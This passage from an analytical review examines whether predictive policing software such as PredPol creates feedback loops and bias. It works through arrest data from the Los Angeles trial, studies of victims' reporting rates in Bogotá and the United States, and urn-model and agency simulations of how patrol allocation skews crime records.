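Officers in a box could arrest people for any offence, including drug possession, not just the crimes the forecast covered. Brantingham and colleagues therefore went back to the trial data and examined all recorded arrests of Black, Latino and white people.

They first compared the ethnic mix. In Southwest, Black people made up 66% of these arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. In Foothill, Latino people made up 69% on both kinds of day. A test that compared the mix within each division and then pooled the results gave a p-value of 0.70, meaning that if the choice of map made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 70% of the time.

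This comparison was unlikely to detect a problem in the boxes, because only about 3% of the arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days were made inside them. A more informative test covers only the arrests inside the boxes. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black people rose from 82 in the analysts' boxes to 182 in the algorithm's, arrests of Latino people from 67 to 112, and arrests of white people from 20 to 32. The Black share rose from 49% to 56%, partly because Southwest, where most of the people arrested were Black, accounted for more of the arrests in the algorithm's boxes. The pooled test again found no significant difference in the mix (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests of white people, it could have missed a moderate difference.

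Brantingham and colleagues next compared the number of arrests. Total arrests in each division changed little, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, and the increase was significant in every division. To find out why, they divided arrests by all the crimes recorded in the boxes, reasoning that if policing were fair, the same percentage of crimes would lead to arrests under either map.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst / algorithm | Recorded crimes in boxes, analyst / algorithm | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst / algorithm |
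|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 / 61 | 221 / 714 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 / 57 | 485 / 1,021 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 / 208 | 993 / 1,937 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

*North Hollywood's algorithm figures are scaled up to match its larger number of analyst days.*

Arrests per crime were significantly lower with the algorithm in Foothill and about the same in the other two divisions. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's boxes had more arrests because they had more crime. That is plausible, since the algorithm was better at finding places with a lot of recorded crime. But the test uses police records to measure crime, which is what the critics object to. The count includes every type of recorded crime, even those that officers discover themselves. If patrols led officers to write up more minor offences without making arrests, arrests per crime would fall even though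 enforcement had increased.

The researchers could have run a better test by counting arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the other map, as Mohler and colleagues did for crimes in Southwest. This would have separated the effect of the patrols from the choice of location. Without it, the doubling could mean either that patrols produced arrests or that the algorithm picked places where the police were already making them.

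### What the trial can show about a loop

The trial compared hot spots chosen by an algorithm with hot spots chosen by analysts. It had no control days without directed patrols, so it can show at most that the algorithm was no more discriminatory than the analysts. Ratcliffe argues that this is the right standard because the alternative to the software is existing policing rather than no policing. The standard is reasonable for a department deciding whether to buy the software, but meeting it does not establish whether either method treats people fairly. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

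The design also could not detect a feedback loop, because a loop builds up over many rounds and the trial switched between maps from day to day. The algorithm and the analysts used the same police records, which covered both algorithm days and analyst days. If patrols on an algorithm day distorted those records, the next analyst map could be distorted too. To observe a loop, researchers would have to run the two methods in separate areas for months or years, with each method learning only from records its own patrols helped create.

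The forecasts did not use arrests either. A drug arrest in a forecast box did not raise that box's rating the next day, because the model counted only the three target crimes. This supports the developers' view that leaving out drug offences breaks the most direct loop. But that break results from the software's design, so the equal ethnic shares of arrests are not further evidence for it.

The analysis leaves out stops and searches. Brantingham and colleagues report that only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public are arrests, and they accept that the software might have increased other kinds of contact. They think this is unlikely, because officers would have had to make more stops while arresting a smaller share of the people they stopped. But that would be less surprising if the additional stops were of people who had done nothing wrong.

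They limit their conclusion to a model that uses reported property crimes and small boxes, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department forecasts discretionary offences or arrests instead. Their conclusion is more cautious than PredPol's marketing, although the published version discloses that two of the three researchers were directors of the company. Those ties are a reason to repeat the trial independently, but its main weaknesses can be seen in the design and the numbers.

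### Forecasts that nobody followed

The closest thing to an independent check comes from The Markup, which obtained arrest records from 11 departments that used PredPol. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. This counts against the fear that each forecast leads to many more arrests, but it also doesn't support PredPol's claim that its patrols lead to fewer.

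The loop may be weak because many officers ignored the forecasts. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,760 predictions for Plainfield with the department's patrol logs. Officers had entered the predicted area at the predicted time in only 129 cases, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers had logged less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. If nobody acts on the forecasts, they can't create a feedback loop, but they can't deter crime either.

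The unvisited boxes in Plainfield also allowed the forecasts to be checked without any effect from patrols. About 0.6% of the robbery or aggravated assault predictions and 0.1% of the burglary predictions matched a reported crime. The Markup's comparison to throwing darts at a map is a little harsh, because any single block rarely has a burglary on a given shift, and only about 1% of the algorithm's boxes in the Los Angeles trial contained a target crime. Still, an officer sent to one of the Plainfield boxes would almost never have had a burglary to prevent.

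### Crimes that officers misrecord

Brantingham (2018), in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, argues that prejudice in how officers classify crimes can skew forecasts in either direction. An officer biased against a victim may play down the crime, for example by recording a burglary as vandalism, which removes it from the forecast and leads to too little policing. An officer biased against a suspect may exaggerate the crime, for example by recording a trespass as a burglary, which adds it to the forecast and leads to too much policing.

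Police learn of most property crime from victims, so Brantingham expects downgrading to be much more common. If so, racial bias in burglary records would tend to draw patrols away from minority neighbourhoods. Drug records in Oakland had the opposite effect, and both effects could occur in the same city.

Brantingham tested how much misrecording it takes to affect a forecast. He simulated a sequence of 620 crimes at one location, using PredPol's type of model with known parameters. He removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random to represent downgrading, refitted the model and repeated each step five times. In other runs he added crimes to represent upgrading. He then checked whether the estimated parameters moved outside their range in five unbiased simulations, where they varied only by chance.

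With downgrading, the estimates mostly stayed within that range until he had removed about 20% of the crimes. Upgrading had a noticeable effect above about 5%. As expected, the baseline rate fell steadily as he removed crimes and rose as he added them.

Bias below these thresholds can still do harm, because they only mark the point at which bias becomes hard to miss at one location. Suppose officers downgrade 15% of burglaries throughout a neighbourhood of 100 boxes. Random variation in the boxes' counts will largely cancel out over a year, but the 15% shortfall will remain, and the neighbourhood will receive fewer patrols than it should. Brantingham notes that a box near twentieth place on the list could drop out after a little downgrading, while one that is always near the top would probably stay.

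He also says that random, uniform misrecording is not very realistic, and that the results could differ if officers misrecorded crimes in clusters. He had no data on how often officers misrecord crimes in either direction. The simulation has no feedback from patrols to records, and it leaves out crimes that victims never report, which probably make a bigger difference.

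## The case that the records are skewed even without a loop

Victims in some places call the police far more often than victims in others, so a forecast trained on their calls will rank those places too high. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) made this case against software trained only on reported crime in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol's founders regard victims' reports as objective data because patrols hardly affect them. But on Akpinar and colleagues' view, a forecast can lead to over-policing in some areas and leave others under-protected even if no patrol ever adds a record.

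### How a district loses its hot spots

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with five cells each, and the police can patrol only four cells. North has 400 burglaries a year and South has 275, but residents report 20% of burglaries in North and 40% in South.

| | Busiest cell | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, burglaries | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
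| North, reports | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| South, burglaries | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| South, reports | 30 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 14 |

Three of the four cells with the most burglaries are in North, but three of the four with the most reports are in South. A department that ranks cells by reports will patrol a South cell with 55 burglaries and skip a North cell with 90. If nothing else changes, next year's reports will look the same, so the mistake will persist but not grow.

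### The Bogotá simulation

Measuring this effect in a real city requires a separate reporting rate for each part of the city, which few surveys provide. Akpinar and colleagues used a survey from Bogotá that does. The city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents, asking whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they told the police. In the results for the first half of 2014, which cover the city's 19 urban districts, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% in Suba to 18% in Usaquén. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% in Usaquén to 33% in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

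Nobody has a full record of unreported crimes, so the researchers simulated both reported and unreported crimes. They generated six years of incidents with a self-exciting model similar to PredPol's, then randomly deleted incidents in each district until they had the number implied by its population and victimisation rate. They treated the remaining incidents as the true crimes. To simulate reporting, they randomly deleted more, keeping only the share that victims in each district report. In Usaquén, this removed 87 of every 100 crimes.

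The researchers trained one forecast on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones, using about four years of data for each. Every day for the next 189 days, each forecast picked as hot spots the 50 squares with the most expected crime. Each square was one kilometre across, and the 50 together covered about 5.7% of the city. They ran the procedure 50 times, with newly simulated crimes each time.

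The forecast trained on all crimes put roughly the right number of hot spots in every district. The forecast trained on reports gave Usaquén, the district with the highest victimisation rate, only about 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, a large district with a reporting rate of 28%, got 126% of the hot spots it should have had, an average of 3.3 too many. In Antonio Nariño, the forecast trained on reports was more than three times as likely as the one trained on all crimes to mark a hot spot on a day when the district had none.

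Another way to compare districts is to ask how much true crime a square needed before the forecast marked it as a hot spot. With complete data, the answer was about 0.5 expected crimes a day in all the districts that regularly had hot spots. With reported data, it varied widely:

| District | Victims per 100 residents | Share of victims who report | Reporting victims per 100 residents | Lowest true crime rate in a predicted hot spot |
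|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18 | 13% | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12 | 15% | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14 | 32% | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13 | 28% | 3.6 | 0.27 |

*The last column shows expected crimes per square per day, averaged over the simulation. The rates are low because the researchers scaled the population down by a factor of 40.*

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get the same attention. The researchers repeated the test with a much simpler forecast, a moving average of each square's past crimes that gives recent days more weight. The results were similar, so the problem doesn't come from PredPol's formula. Any department that ranks places by reported crime, even with pins on a map, should expect the same problem.

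Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but it often put them in the wrong squares. *Modelling underreported Spatio-temporal Crime Events* (2023) later used the same survey rates to estimate true crime in each square.

### How far the Bogotá result can be trusted

If a simulation deletes more crimes in one district than in another, a forecast trained on the remaining crimes will be skewed toward the second, so the direction of these errors was certain from the start. The study adds an estimate of their size, and that estimate depends on the survey.

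The survey's district samples are small. If its 10,000 respondents were evenly spread, each district had about 525, of whom about 65 had been victims. A reporting rate based on 65 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Even if victims in all 19 districts were equally likely to report, a survey of this size could produce rates nearly as far apart as 13% and 33%. The simulation shows how gaps of this size would affect a forecast, but it is weaker evidence that Bogotá has them.

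The simulation also counts every crime equally, although victims are more likely to report serious ones. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's reporting rate is low partly because burglary and theft make up more of its crime. If its residents mostly leave minor thefts unreported, a forecast based on reports will give more weight to serious offences, which a police chief might well prefer. Some of what the study counts as under-policing could then be a reasonable allocation of police. This argument doesn't apply where victims don't report serious crimes out of fear or distrust.

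The errors also did not consistently work against the poor. Usaquén, the district that lost the most hot spots, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest, though it contains some poor neighbourhoods. The districts with too many hot spots ranged from middle-class Antonio Nariño to Kennedy, which is working and lower class. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, had a low reporting rate of 17%. The researchers had no data on respondents' race or ethnicity. The study therefore supports the claim that reported crime can misdirect patrols, but not the claim that it misdirects them towards a disadvantaged group, which depends on who reports crime.

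### Who reports in the United States

The share of crimes reported to police in the United States varies by type of area, but much less for some crimes than others. Wang and Thompson (2025) pooled four years of the government's victim survey in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*.

| Crime | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 38% | 43% | 51% |
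| Robbery | 63% | 49% | 73% |
| All property crime | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Other theft | 20% | 28% | 31% |

*Share of victimisations that the police heard about, by where the victim lives.*

These figures partly support PredPol's choice of crimes. For burglary and car theft, the differences in reporting between areas are small enough to be due to chance. Almost the whole gap in property crime comes from the "other theft" category, which is broad enough to include theft from vehicles, the third crime in the Los Angeles trials. But the comparison is coarse, because a forecast ranks blocks within one city, and reporting rates in two urban neighbourhoods could differ a great deal while the urban average stayed at 42%. The survey also classifies victims by where they live, as the Bogotá survey did, so it doesn't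 measure how often people report crimes that happen in a particular place.

In surveys, violent crimes against Black victims are reported to the police at least as often as those against white or Hispanic victims, even though Black Americans trust the police less on average. According to Tapp and Coen, the police learned of 51% of violent crimes against Black victims in 2024 and 48% of those against white and Hispanic victims. The year before, the figures were 56% for Black victims, 42% for white victims and 48% for Hispanic victims. In an older study, which Akpinar and colleagues summarise, Xie and Lauritsen found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations.

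If that pattern held across a city, a Black neighbourhood could have roughly 50% more records than a white one with the same number of assaults. Police following a forecast based on those records would then send it extra patrols, even if officers recorded every report faithfully. Brantingham expected that when officers downgraded crimes, forecasts would instead shift away from minority neighbourhoods. Determining which effect is larger requires local data.

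Neighbourhood poverty is also a poor guide to how much crime gets reported. Earlier research summarised in the Bogotá study links severe disadvantage to less reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults. In the national survey, the police learned of 56% of violent crimes against people in households earning under $25,000 in 2024, the highest share for any income group, but only 39% in 2023, a lower share than for most other groups. Reporting varies more consistently with age. In 2024 the police learned of 22% of violent crimes against victims aged 12 to 17 and 58% of those against victims aged 65 or over, and both figures were similar in 2023. Places where teenagers are the usual victims, such as the streets around a school, are therefore likely to look safer in police data than they are.

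The swings between the two years are a reason for caution about the 2024 figures. The share of robberies reported to the police apparently jumped from 42% to 73%, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults fell from 46% to 24%. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, was testing a new questionnaire that year and gave the old one to only half the usual sample. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher says the smaller sample is the most likely reason for the rise in reporting of serious violence.

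Non-response may be a bigger problem than sample size. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that only about 49% of the people selected took part and the published margins of error don't account for this. People who avoid the police may also avoid government interviewers. If so, the survey overstates reporting most in communities that trust the authorities least, and part of the surprising result for Black victims could be due to who agreed to answer.

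Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, give no reporting rates, and the final report is due in 2027. Their numbers suggest that the old questionnaire missed many crimes. For 2024, the estimate from the new one was 910,530 rapes and sexual assaults, 62% more than from the old one, but the two estimates for robbery were about the same. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the gap between the two versions tends to be widest for crimes that victims often don't report. The true reporting rates for those crimes are probably lower than the published ones.

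### Whether policing changes reporting

So far, reporting rates have been a fixed feature of each area. If policing changes them, victims' reports do not escape feedback after all.

The best-known evidence comes from Milwaukee. In October 2004, a group of mostly off-duty police officers beat an unarmed Black man, Frank Jude, leaving him with a concussion and broken facial bones. The public learned of it on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* reported it on its front page. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) compared 911 calls reporting crime before and after that date. They fitted a trend to the weekly calls from each of 596 small neighbourhoods before the story, projected it forward and measured how far the later calls fell below it. The model allowed for the season, lasting differences between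 neighbourhoods and the number of crimes police recorded each week.

Residents made an estimated 22,200 or so fewer calls over the following year than they otherwise would have, a drop of roughly one in six. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the loss. Calls there stayed below the projected level for more than a year, while the fall in white neighbourhoods was small and soon reversed. Calls about car accidents did not fall, which suggests that the cause was not a general change in how people used 911. Black neighbourhoods had started from 5.6 crime calls a week, compared with 1.7 in white ones, so the story appears to have reduced their reliance on the police without ending it.

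Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on one large outlier, the last week in the series, 47 weeks after the story. Desmond and colleagues had fitted a curve to the weeks after the story, and an extreme value at the end can change the shape of the whole curve. Without that week, the same model showed no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violence, so the effect is not secure enough to build a model on. Methods that relied on weeks closer to the story found no decline either. In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), Desmond and colleagues accepted that the outlier deserved scrutiny but still concluded that calls from Black neighbourhoods had fallen.

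The dispute also doesn't resolve a more basic problem. As Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) point out, the number of 911 calls depends both on how much crime happens and on how much of it people report. Calls can fall because crime has fallen, or hold steady while crime rises because people report less of it. Controlling for recorded crime doesn't solve this, since most recorded crime begins with a report.

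*Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2024) compares 911 calls with gunshots detected by rooftop microphones, which many US cities use to record gunfire whether or not anyone reports it. For 13 cities, the researchers divided the number of 911 calls from neighbourhoods with microphones by the number of gunshots detected there. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, this ratio fell by more than half and stayed low until the end of the year. Detected gunshots more than doubled within weeks, while calls dropped by nearly 25%.

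The fall in the ratio exaggerates the change in reporting. Most 911 calls have nothing to do with gunfire, so if shootings double and nothing else changes, the ratio halves even if people are just as willing to call. The 25% drop in calls is more informative, though the pandemic and the protests could also have changed other kinds of crime. Where Ang and colleagues could identify calls about gunshots, those calls rose for about four weeks, then fell quickly and stayed down. In the national victim survey, people who hadn't reported a crime also became more likely to cite mistrust of the police or fear of harassment. Together, these findings make a real decline in reporting likely, but not one of 50%.

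Ang and colleagues describe other studies with mixed results. One found that calls fell in Los Angeles but rose in New York in the months after Floyd's murder. Another found no change in calls after dozens of less publicised killings by the Minneapolis police, although gunfire nearby increased.

All of this research concerns scandals, but a feedback loop would require ordinary patrols and stops to change reporting, and there is less evidence on whether they do. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study by Lee Ann Slocum, which found that people whom the police had stopped or approached were less likely to report later crimes, especially if they were Black or poor. Ang and colleagues mention a study of Dallas by Elisa Jácome, which found that Hispanic residents reported more crime when immigration authorities there began to concentrate on violent offenders. Both studies suggest that broad enforcement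 discourages reporting even without a scandal.

More police can also have the opposite effect, raising the share of crime that gets recorded. Residents may be more willing to report a theft if they expect an officer to come, and a larger force has more time to write up reports. Levitt found in 1998 that the reporting of household larceny rises slightly with police numbers. In a 2012 study of England and Wales, Ben Vollaard and Joseph Hamed found that more police were associated with less violent crime in victim surveys. The difference did not show in police statistics because larger forces recorded a greater share of the violence.

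### A second loop

These effects would create a loop based on victims' reports instead of officers' discoveries. Patrols would change how many crimes residents report or the police record, which would change the forecast and, in turn, where the police patrol.

Where police presence encourages reporting, an area with more patrols produces more reports per crime, so it appears to have more crime and attracts still more patrols. The effect is modest at the strength Levitt found. Suppose two areas have equal crime, residents of one report twice as often, and the department divides patrols in proportion to reports. The split of patrols starts at two to one and settles at about 2.3 to one. If residents of both areas were equally willing to report, an initial 60/40 split of patrols would produce only about 6% more reports in the first area, and the skew would nearly vanish within two rounds of reallocation.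 However, Levitt compared whole cities, and the response to an extra patrol on one block could be larger or smaller.

Where heavy policing discourages people from reporting crime, reports from the area fall, its forecast falls and patrols move elsewhere. If this effect were as strong as Levitt's but in the opposite direction, the split in the same example would settle at about 1.8 to one instead of 2.3 to one. That is an improvement in the example, because the two areas have equal crime. But if the first area got more patrols because it had twice as much crime, the same shift would take protection away from people who need it. The department could easily conclude from the falling reports that its patrols had worked.

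The outcome is worse if the forecast also uses offences that officers discover. Residents of a heavily policed area may stop reporting burglaries while patrols continue to record drug possession and disorder. The total number of records might hardly change, but a larger share would be for offences that officers look for rather than crimes that residents want solved.

Officers' behaviour can change at the same time. *Police violence fatalities and trust in communities*, which applied the Milwaukee design to another city, found that officers moved their proactive work from predominantly Black neighbourhoods to other areas. If residents also call less after such an event, fewer crimes in those neighbourhoods will be recorded through either calls or proactive work, and a forecast will show crime falling there even if it has not.

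## Whether the loop runs away, settles or fades

Patrols can change the records by altering what officers discover, what residents report and how many offences people commit. The size of the resulting skew depends partly on how patrols are assigned. In the example of two equal areas, a 60/40 split of patrols lasted indefinitely under one deployment rule and became 100/0 under another. Mathematical models can show what produces each outcome and how quickly it develops, though all of them leave out something important about real policing.

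### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. They picture the police records as an urn that holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers an incident there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. A's share of the balls is therefore both the forecast for A and the chance that the officer will go there the next day.

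The basic version assumes that nobody reports crime, that the software keeps only a count of incidents, and that the probability of a visit to an area turning up an incident equals the area's true crime rate. This last assumption is generous to the police, since it rules out selective enforcement. Crime rates never change, so patrols deter nobody. Ensign and colleagues regard the forecast as correct if an area with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols. A department might reasonably prefer the split that prevents the most crime, but the proportional split is a convenient standard for measuring how far the records drift from the truth.

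If A and B have the same crime rate, A's share of the balls eventually stops moving, but chance decides where. The final share *x* follows a beta distribution, which depends only on the starting counts $n_A$ and $n_B$:

$$f(x) \propto x^{\,n_A-1}(1-x)^{\,n_B-1}$$

The average of this distribution is A's starting share. Its spread depends on how many records the police had at the start. With 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's final share falls between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases. With three balls for A and two for B, the average is still 60%, but a typical run ends 20 percentage points away from it. With one ball each, every final split is equally likely.

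The crime rate does not appear in the formula, so the model cannot detect that the two areas have the same rate. An officer who chose an area by tossing a fair coin each day would find this out. The forecast persists as in the earlier example, but now chance also affects it. A few lucky discoveries can move the forecast early on, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills.

But if the areas differ even slightly, for example with crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends all the time in B. When the urn is evenly split, visits to B add 11 balls for every 10 that visits to A add, so B's share of the balls rises and the officer goes there more often. That share can settle only at 0 or 1, and any B balls in the urn are enough to move it away from 0.

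The starting counts don't affect this result. Even if A began with 90% of the records, B would eventually get all the patrols. Past over-policing therefore isn't what makes the loop run away, which doesn't fit the usual criticism very well. A neighbourhood that the police had unfairly singled out would lose all its patrols if visits there turned up slightly less than visits elsewhere, though this could take a very long time.

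### Memory and speed

Ensign and colleagues prove where the urn ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. The times in the table below, which are not theirs, come from following the average path of the same model, with crime rates of 10% and 11% and patrols split evenly at the start.

| Records used for each forecast | Time until B gets nine patrols for every one in A |
|---|---|
| The last round's only | About 23 rounds |
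| The last 365 days, updated daily | About 12 years |
| All records ever made, starting with 100 per area | About 32 trillion visits |

If the department uses only the last round of records, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by 10% each round, as in Harcourt's ratchet. After 23 rounds, the ratio is about nine times its starting value ($1.1^{23} \approx 9$). If the department uses a year of records, the average record is six months old, so the same 10% growth takes about six months.

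If the department keeps everything, old records from the period of even patrols hold the forecast back. The two counts then follow

$$\frac{n_B}{100} = \left(\frac{n_A}{100}\right)^{1.1}$$

and B has nine times as many records as A only when $n_A$ reaches $100 \times 9^{10}$, or about 350 billion. The urn would by then contain about 3.5 trillion records. A department that made 1,000 visits a day would need almost 90 million years. A runaway loop that is certain in theory can therefore be irrelevant in practice, and the finding about 10% and 11% means little without the length of the memory.

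A long memory also preserves an old skew, while a short one makes the forecast more sensitive to chance. Suppose two areas have equal crime and a department has 100 patrol shifts a month, each of which discovers one offence. If the department picks the area for each shift at random, in proportion to last month's records, chance alone will send every shift to one area after about 140 months on average.

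Ensign and colleagues ran the urn on Oakland drug records and survey estimates that Lum and Isaac had assembled. They used a fairly short memory, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, so a record lasted about 100 days on average. They compared the city's busiest area, which had 609 recorded incidents, with the second busiest, which had 379, and with a randomly chosen area that had seven. The survey estimates of daily drug use were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents. Based on these estimates, the busiest area should have received 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the second busiest and 61.0% when paired with the random one.

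The researchers ran a 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times. When they used only discovered incidents, the busiest area's share went to 100% in both comparisons. They report similar results when no balls disappear, but that must take much longer. By the arithmetic above, the busiest area's share against the second busiest would then rise only from 62% to about 70% in 1,000 days.

They also tested PredPol's published algorithm on the same pairs of areas. The algorithm predicted each area's rate from the previous 180 days of records, and the simulated department chose an area each day at random, with probability proportional to its predicted rate. Over 300 one-year runs, the predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. This is good evidence that the algorithm could not learn the true rates from discovered drug offences, but weaker evidence of a runaway loop,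 because the runs did not all move toward the same extreme.

### Adding reported incidents

In the fuller version of the urn model, residents of both areas report incidents every day, wherever the officer happens to be. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the rates at which visits discover incidents, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates at which residents report them. The forecast gives discovered incidents a weight $w_d$ and reported incidents a weight $w_r$, which add up to 1. If the officer goes to A on a share *x* of days, the urn gains on average

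$$w_d d_A x + w_r r_A \ \text{ balls for A,} \qquad w_d d_B (1-x) + w_r r_B \ \text{ balls for B}$$

The forecast stops moving when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. Solving for that point gives A's long-run share of patrols:

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}$$

Here $\lambda^* = r_A/(r_A+r_B)$ is A's share of the reports, and the correct answer if residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime. The other quantity,

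$$\kappa = \frac{w_r\,(r_A+r_B)}{w_d\,(d_B-d_A)}$$

compares the total weight of the reports with the difference between the areas in what patrols discover. When κ is large, the reports dominate and $x^*$ is close to $\lambda^*$. When it is close to zero, the loop dominates and the area with less crime gets almost nothing.

At crime rates of 10% and 11%, the lower-crime area should receive 47.6% of the patrols. The formula gives the following results:

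| Weight on reported incidents | Discovered incidents as a share of the weighted records | Lower-crime area's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 46.4% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 37.6% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Equal weights do not mean equal numbers, because the officer can discover incidents in only one area a day while residents report from both.

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reported incidents can weaken the loop but not remove it. With equal weights, however, the remaining error is only 1.2 percentage points, too small for any department to notice. Their simplified formula, $\lambda^*\kappa/(\kappa+1)$, gives 45.5% instead of 46.4%, which makes the error look almost twice as large. The loop becomes severe only when nearly all the records come from patrols, which is broadly true of drug possession but not of burglary.

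The error is larger when crime rates differ more between areas. At rates of 10% and 20% with equal weights, the lower-crime area gets 26.8% of patrols instead of 33.3%. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a problem for forecasting, since a department has little use for a forecast unless crime rates differ. In the Oakland comparisons, the formula gives the busiest area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, and 66% instead of 61.0%. The simulations with both reported and discovered incidents also settled at the wrong share, though well short of 100%. The researchers suspect that even this is optimistic, because they assumed patrols have no effect on reporting. Their proposed remedy, a filter on discovered incidents, removes the error in the model.

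The table doesn't show that reports also make the long-run share independent of the starting counts, so even a small flow of reports will eventually erase a skew left by past patrols. But the forecast then takes on any skew in the reports. If the areas have equal crime, it settles exactly where differential reporting alone would have put the patrols.

### The EU agency's simulations

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), varied more of these conditions in computer simulations. The simulations modelled two districts with about 200 crimes a month and updated the forecast every week. When the districts were alike and patrols followed each one's share of the records, a starting split of 80/20 did not change, as the urn model would predict.

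The researchers then replaced the simple shares with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method that sorts cases into categories by probability. With the same starting split, all the patrols were in one district after about 40 weeks. This also happened when patrols started evenly split and the districts had equal crime. In ten such runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times. Some runs took 75 weeks and one took more than 400.

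FRA concludes that machine learning magnifies small differences in the data, and says at one point that a loop can occur only when a department uses such an algorithm. Its results contradict the second claim, because the loop also ran away under the simple rule once crime rates differed and few or no victims reported. The first claim is probably too broad. A classifier normally picks the likelier category, so if the simulation used one to assign each predicted crime to a district, a district that was only slightly likelier would receive all of them. The fault would then be in how the department used the probabilities rather than in the learning itself.

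The simulations also varied how easily police could see crime in each district. If nobody reported crime, all the patrols could end up in the district with less crime because more of it was visible. In the urn model, the outcome depends only on how often a visit produces a record. Suppose a drug offence is taking place during 20% of visits to district A, but officers notice only a quarter of these offences because most drug use there is indoors. In district B, an offence is taking place during 10% of visits, but officers notice three-quarters of them because dealing happens on the street. Visits then produce records 5% of the time in A and 7.5% in B, so B eventually gets every patrol despite having half as much crime. In Oakland, too, a real difference in visibility could have driven a runaway loop without any difference in drug use.

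Victims' reports limited the feedback loop when victims in both districts reported crime at the same rate. But if one district had slightly less crime and its victims reported at more than twice the rate of those in the other, it could still get most of the patrols.

A second set of simulations used a self-exciting model similar to PredPol's on a grid of 25 cells. Every cell had the same true crime rate, but five began with higher recorded rates. Police sent five times as many patrols to each hot spot as to any other cell. Over the first simulated year, predicted crime rose in those five cells and fell in the rest. In the second year, the pattern changed little apart from random fluctuations.

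The skew grew and then levelled off, so the loop amplified it but did not run away. It likely levelled off because a hot spot could never have more than five times the police presence of another cell, which limited how many extra crimes police could discover there.

The problem occurred even when the initial records were accurate. The researchers set both the historical and the true crime rates to match car thefts in Berlin's 138 subdistricts in 2019. After a year, the model overestimated crime in the 20 cells with the highest historical rates. These cells did have more car theft, so it made sense to patrol them, but the records exaggerated the difference.

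The two sets of simulations appear to differ in how much history matters. With two districts, the initial split of patrols mattered less than anything else the researchers varied, but on the grid the historical rates dominated the result. The deployment rules may explain the difference. Patrols allocated by share can shift gradually towards the district where they find more, whereas a list of five hot spots gives the cells already on it a fivefold advantage over any cell that might replace them.

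### Hot spots from random data

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue that an algorithm can create a feedback loop without any bias in the data. They scattered simulated crimes at random over 1,600 cells, used five days of these crimes to start a predictive policing model, and ran it for 40 days. They report that the model still produced biased feedback loops, and they attribute this to the theory behind self-exciting models, which may treat a chance cluster as the start of a series.

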